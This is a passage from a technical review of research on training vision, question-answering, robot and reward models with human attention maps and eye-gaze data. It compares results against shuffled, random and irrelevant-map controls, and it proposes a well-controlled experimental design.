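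The accuracy gains are harder to attribute to the maps. When the researchers trained ResNet50 and VGG16 with the same recipe but without the maps, the two networks only matched their published accuracy, so the recipe doesn't explain their gains. The researchers didn't run that check on the transformer. The main comparisons also include only networks trained with the right maps and networks trained with none, so maps of the wrong photographs might have helped too.

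### Spotting synthetic faces

A network trained on a few kinds of fake face may learn quirks that other fakes don't share. Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2021), in *CYBORG*, tested whether maps of the regions people relied on could prevent this. They showed 363 online workers pairs of faces, one real and one synthetic, and asked them to say which was which and highlight the regions that supported their decision. They kept only the highlights from correct decisions, which gave them maps for 919 real and 902 synthetic faces.

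During training, they compared each human map with the network's class activation map, which shows how much each region contributes to the chosen category. The loss for each image was

$$L = -\alpha \log p + (1-\alpha)\,\lVert s_{\text{human}} - s_{\text{model}} \rVert^2$$

where p is the probability that the network gives to the right answer and the s's are the two maps. With α at 0.5, both goals had equal weight.

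Boyd and colleagues report that the human maps significantly improved accuracy with four network designs, each trained ten times, on a test set of 600,000 synthetic faces from six generators. Ordinary training on seven times as many images didn't reach the same accuracy. Replacing the human maps with automatic outlines of the parts of the face didn't either, so the improvement depended on more than a general indication of where the face was.

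One of the six test generators, StyleGAN2, had also supplied some of the training images, although the paper describes all six as withheld from training. The test was therefore slightly easier than described, but the other five generators were new to the networks, so the result is still fairly good evidence that human maps can help under distribution shift.

Highlighting may also have made the workers more accurate. They were right 69.2% of the time, while people in an earlier study did no better than chance on the same kind of task without highlighting. The highlighting itself may not explain the difference, because the two studies had different participants and highlighting made people spend longer on each pair. Developers who collect preferences could still try asking judges to mark what decided their choice, which might improve the choice as well as record a reason for it.

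### Wrong regions that worked just as well

The most serious challenge to these results comes from visual question answering, in which a model answers a written question about a picture. These models often guess the answer from the question alone. For example, if the answer to most training questions that begin "What sport" is "tennis", a model can do well by answering "tennis" without using the picture.

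The VQA-CPv2 test exposes this habit by changing how common each answer is between training and testing. Two methods, HINT and SCR, had raised accuracy on it by 8 to 10 percentage points by making models more sensitive to regions that people considered relevant. HINT used human attention maps of the kind described in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016), where people sharpened parts of a blurred picture until they could answer a question about it. SCR used people's written explanations to find the relevant regions.

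In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated both methods with deliberately bad guidance. One version reversed the importance scores, so the model learned to favour regions people had considered irrelevant. Others assigned the scores at random. The table shows accuracy (%) on VQA-CPv2 and on VQAv2, an ordinary test where the common answers stay the same.

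| Guidance | HINT, VQA-CPv2 | SCR, VQA-CPv2 | HINT, VQAv2 | SCR, VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 40.1 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Relevant regions | 48.2 | 49.1 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0 | 49.2 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| Random regions | 48.1 | 49.1 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| New random regions at every pass through the data | 48.1 | 49.2 | 59.4 | 61.5 |

On VQA-CPv2, the differences between good and bad guidance were not statistically significant. All the guided versions also did worse than the unguided model on the training questions; HINT with relevant regions got 73.9% right, compared with 84.0% for the unguided model. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the extra loss simply disrupted the model's guessing habits. This helps when the common answers change between training and test, but it lowered accuracy on VQAv2, where they stay the same.

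They confirmed this with a loss that used no pictures or maps. It pushed the model to give every possible answer, right or wrong, a score of zero. Applied to a fixed 1% of the training data, it raised VQA-CPv2 accuracy to 48.9%.

Training models on relevant regions had some effect on which regions they relied on. These models gave a correct answer while relying on a relevant region more often than models trained on bad guidance did. Even so, the most influential region was among the three most relevant in only about 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's.

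*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) offers a reasonable defense of visual guidance. It argues that these tests include many questions for which the model never receives the relevant visual information, so no guidance could help on those questions. The usual way of turning a marked area into a list of objects also includes nearby objects. On one dataset, this method counted 5.4 objects per question as relevant, when only 2.6 matched what the question was about. Human guidance this imprecise may be little better than random guidance.

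Where a model looks can affect its accuracy. *Attention in Reasoning* (2022) replaced a trained question-answering model's attention while it was answering. Random attention lowered accuracy by 7.4 percentage points, and attention on the correct regions raised it by 8.0. But the experiment gave the model the correct regions for each test question, so it doesn't show that a model trained on human attention maps would find them by itself.

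### Why researchers should shuffle the maps

Training a model on human attention maps has several effects at once. It adds a second objective, which can prevent overfitting. It may teach general habits, such as favoring the middle of the image or concentrating on one compact area. It also shows the model what matters in each picture, and only this last effect requires a person to have looked at that picture.

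A shuffled-map control separates this last effect from the others by giving each training picture a human map that belongs to another. The model still sees realistic maps, with the usual sizes, shapes and central bias, but they no longer correspond to the pictures. The total gain then splits into two parts:

$$\text{total gain} = (\text{shuffled} - \text{none}) + (\text{matched} - \text{shuffled})$$

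Each word stands for the performance of a model trained that way. The term in the second brackets is the benefit of having the right map.

Random scores are a rougher control, because they look nothing like human maps and may be harder for a network to fit. A difference between human and random maps could come from how smooth the maps are. Shrestha's experiments found almost no difference. HINT gained 8.1 points on VQA-CPv2 with human maps and 8.0 with random regions.

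### Six ways of using the same eye movements

*Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, by Sarch, Campbell and colleagues, compares imitation with looser uses of gaze and includes shuffled controls. The researchers recorded the eye movements of 58 people over 7,109 trials of reading charts, counting objects and searching crowded pictures. They used 6,411 trials for training and 698 for testing.

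The researchers wanted a model to reason in steps and give the coordinates of the spot each step referred to. A model with 122 billion parameters wrote the training examples. It was given the picture, the question and usually the person's fixations, but not the correct answer. The researchers drew 25 attempts per trial, filtered out those with wrong answers, repetition or contradictions, and fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on the rest. The finished model needs no eye-tracker, because it receives only a picture and a question.

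The training examples used gaze in six ways. Most of the fine-tuned models then went through reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers and proper format but not human-like gaze. The table shows average accuracy (%) on six benchmarks and how well the coordinates matched human gaze, in bits per fixation.

| Use of gaze in the examples | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Gaze match | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Gaze match |
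|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 0.71 | 68.8 | 0.99 |
| Raw fixations, with what people said aloud | 50.2 | 0.96 | 63.3 | 1.02 |
| A step for every fixation | 55.9 | 1.04 | 65.3 | 1.03 |
| A step for every fixation, from shuffled trials | 55.8 | 0.01 | not tested | not tested |
| Steps for selected fixations only | 62.8 | 0.82 | 67.3 | 0.99 |
| Fixations as a flexible prior | 65.3 | 0.84 | 68.8 | 1.15 |

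The flexible prior let the large model skip fixations and add spots where nobody had looked. Its instructions were to rely on the image whenever the image conflicted with the fixations.

To calculate the gaze match, the researchers spread a probability distribution q around the model's coordinates and checked how much probability it gave to the N places where a person looked, compared with a uniform distribution u:

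$$\text{match} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log_2 \frac{q(h_j)}{u}$$

Here h_j is the position of fixation j. A match of 1 means that the distribution made human fixations twice as likely, by geometric mean, as uniform guessing did. Half of people's fixations predicted the other half with a match of 1.97, making them almost four times as likely as uniform guessing did.

Training the model to imitate every fixation barely changed its accuracy, which was 55.5% before any of this training and 55.9% after. Fixations from the wrong trials worked just as well. The correct fixations taught the model where people look but did not improve its answers. Accuracy rose to 62.8% when the large model selected among the fixations, with the examples written by the same three-stage procedure.

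The comparison between no gaze and the flexible prior is also fairly well controlled, because the large model generated both sets of examples in a single stage. Learning from the large model without gaze added 8.7 points and gaze added another 1.1, so most of the improvement came from the large model.

An appendix reports a shuffled control for the flexible prior as well, with an accuracy of 63.4%. Accuracy was therefore 0.8 points lower with the wrong gaze than with none, and 1.9 points higher with the right gaze than with the wrong one. This is some evidence that the content of the gaze mattered. But the margins of error come from repeating the tests three times, not the training, so a difference of one or two points could still depend on the training run.

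Reinforcement learning removed the accuracy advantage, and both models finished at 68.8%. It also raised the gaze match of the model trained without gaze data from 0.71 to 0.99. Learning to answer correctly increased the match more than adding gaze to the fine-tuning examples had.

Two differences remained: the gaze-trained model matched people better (1.15 compared with 0.99), and its coordinates were more reliable. Another language model checked one coordinate and the claim attached to it in each of 1,500 answers from each model. The picture supported the claim and the coordinate was on or near its target in 74.9% of the gaze-trained model's answers, compared with 70.5% of the other model's. Two people who rated 100 answers agreed with that combined verdict 84% and 86% of the time.

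The gaze-trained model also more often divided the task into parts and used landmarks to navigate the picture, while the other model more often settled on an answer and then checked it. Coordinates that point to the right bar may help someone reading a chart with the model, even if its answers are no more accurate, because they make a claim easier to check. They don't establish that the model based its answer on that claim.

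### A penalty and a crosshair for robots

Robotics researchers have tried both penalising a model for not looking where people look and showing it where to look. *GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) recorded operators' gaze while they controlled a robot remotely, and added a penalty for differences between that gaze and the robot model's attention. The average success rate on 18 tasks rose from 48.1% to 58.6%.

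Success depended heavily on the strength of the penalty, λ. On six of the tasks, success was 59.5% without a penalty, 73.5% with λ at 0.001, 58.0% at 0.01 and 38.0% at 10. The main results use the best of these strengths, so they may slightly overstate the gain, which averaged 14 points on those six tasks and about 9 on the other twelve.

On the same six tasks, the researchers replaced the gaze with other targets. Uniform attention gave 49.5% success and attention on the centre gave 55.5%, both lower than without the penalty. Targets from an automatic model of what stands out in a picture raised success to 67.2%, which was more than half of the gain from real gaze. The researchers didn't test shuffled gaze, but these results make it unlikely that the penalty helps regardless of its target.

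In *Gaze Prompts*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead drew a crosshair on the robot's camera image where the operator was looking. When the robot works alone, a small network predicts where to put the crosshair. Success on six tasks rose from 26.3% to 56.0%. With an attention penalty, success averaged 33.3% and was lower than without gaze on two tasks, perhaps because the researchers kept a penalty strength chosen for an earlier project.

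During fine-tuning, every image from the robot's head camera carried a crosshair. When the crosshair was removed after training, success on a bowl-stacking task fell from 72% to 58%. This suggests that the robot was still using the cue, but with 50 attempts in each condition, chance could explain a drop of that size. Some of the drop may also have come from the robot's unfamiliarity with images that had no crosshair.

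A ball-catching task gives clearer evidence about what gaze contributes. The success rate was 14% without a cue, 10% with a crosshair in a random place and 12% with one on the ball. It rose to 38% when the crosshair marked where a calculation predicted the ball would go, and to 52% when it marked where operators were predicted to look. Operators had looked ahead to where they would catch the ball, and their gaze settled there almost a second before their arms moved. The difference between the calculation and predicted gaze could be due to chance, but both did much better than marking the ball's current position.

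### Matching people is only a proxy

Developers want a model to use the right evidence, and a match with human attention is an imperfect measure of that, much as a reward model's score is an imperfect measure of quality. In Sarch and colleagues' fine-tuned models, explaining every fixation gave the best gaze match (1.04) but nearly the worst accuracy.

A weak penalty on the mismatch between where a model looks and where people look can help where a strong one does harm. Suppose a robot has learned to pick up a cup that always stood on a blue cloth in training. It can find the cup by looking at the cup or at the cloth, and both give a task loss of 0.30. Operators looked at the cup, so the mismatch is 0.5 if the robot looks at the cup and 2.0 if it looks at the cloth. Since the task loss is the same, any penalty above zero favours looking at the cup, which will still work when someone changes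 the cloth.

Now suppose the robot's task loss would fall to 0.20 if it also watched its gripper. Operators rarely looked at the gripper, so watching it raises the mismatch to 1.5. The total loss is 0.30 + 0.5λ for the cup alone and 0.20 + 1.5λ for the cup and gripper. If λ is below 0.1, the robot keeps watching its gripper. If λ is higher, it gives up useful information about the gripper to match the operators' gaze more closely.

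A weak penalty therefore mainly affects which strategy a model learns when several do equally well on the task. This would explain why gaze helps most when the training data contain shortcuts, as the synthetic faces probably did. As with a KL penalty, developers have to set the strength by measuring something other than the quantity they are optimising. They can also drop the human target once it has shaped the model's early behaviour, as reinforcement learning in effect did in the study by Sarch and colleagues.

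### Human eyes and memory

Gaze data reflect the limits of human vision, much as preference data reflect the limits of the judges, such as how much they could read in three minutes. People see fine detail only near the point they are looking at, so they must move their eyes to take in a chart. They also look back at things instead of remembering them. A model that receives the whole picture at once has less need to do either.

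When Sarch and colleagues trained a model to explain every human fixation, it learned the human habit of looking back at things already seen. After reinforcement learning, the share of its answers that revisited earlier observations was 54.8 percentage points higher than in the original model, and its reasoning often became confused or repetitive. People also use things they never look at directly. This may be why the flexible prior, which could add locations beyond the human fixations, was 2.5 points more accurate after fine-tuning than a selection of human fixations alone.

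Some eye movements transfer better to models because they reflect the task rather than how the human eye works. For example, looking ahead to where a ball will arrive helps both people and robots catch it. Developers could therefore try to keep the parts of a gaze record that relate to the task and discard the rest, although a person or a model would have to identify those parts.

### Who was looking, and what for

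Preferences and gaze records both depend on a person's knowledge and instructions. Boyd and colleagues tried to account for knowledge by discarding highlights from wrong decisions, but with two faces to choose from, people can be right by luck. If workers either knew the answer or guessed, a success rate of 69.2% means they knew it 38.4% of the time and guessed correctly 30.8% of the time. Nearly 45% of the highlights kept would then have come from people who couldn't tell which face was fake. Each map combined several people's highlights, which reduces the effect of stray marks but not of a mistaken idea that many people share.

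Choosing viewers by how well they do over many examples would be a better filter. For medical images or legal documents, that probably means paying experts. Researchers could test whether experts are worth the expense by recording where novices and experts look on the same material, training one model on each group's attention maps, and comparing the two models.

The task matters too. *Understanding More about Human and Machine Attention in Deep Neural Networks* (Lai, Khan and colleagues, 2019) used gaze from people who had a task to do, because people attend to different things when they are simply looking around. Networks whose attention was closer to people's were better at outlining the most noticeable object in a picture and at telling similar categories apart. Pushing attention towards human gaze brought little improvement in recognising actions in videos.

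The same applies to text. Someone reading for pleasure can skip a date that someone checking facts should compare with the source. Developers who want attention data for fact-checking have to ask readers to check facts.

### What a sound experiment would include

Suppose a developer wants to know whether highlights would improve a reward model for summaries. Annotators compare pairs of summaries and highlight the words that decided each choice. The developer then trains several reward models from the same starting point, for the same number of steps:

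- one on the comparisons alone
- one with each annotator's own highlights
- one with highlights moved from other pairs to similar positions in the text
- one with highlights that a program produced, for example by marking names and numbers
- one on the comparisons plus as many extra ones as the highlighting budget would have bought

If the real and moved highlights help equally, the developer can keep the auxiliary loss and stop paying for highlights. If the program's highlights help as much as the annotators', people aren't needed to make them. The extra comparisons test whether highlighting is worth paying for, which most studies of human attention leave open.

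The strength of the auxiliary loss needs tuning separately for each version, on examples that are not in the final test. Using the same strength for every version could make the moved highlights look worse than they are, if that strength happens to suit the real ones. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show how much the results vary.

Agreement with the annotators is not enough to measure success, so the developer should also train a policy against each reward model and have people count the unsupported claims in its summaries, giving them the source text and plenty of time. Doing this at several levels of optimisation would show whether highlights delay the decline in quality, and repeating it on news or medical reports would test robustness to distribution shift. A deletion test would show whether a reward model uses the highlighted words.

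These comparisons need more data than many experiments so far have used. With 50 attempts per model and success rates near 50%, the difference must be at least about 28 percentage points for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a two-point difference at around 65% accuracy takes roughly 9,000 test questions per model, or fewer if both models answer the same questions and the analysis compares their answers question by question.
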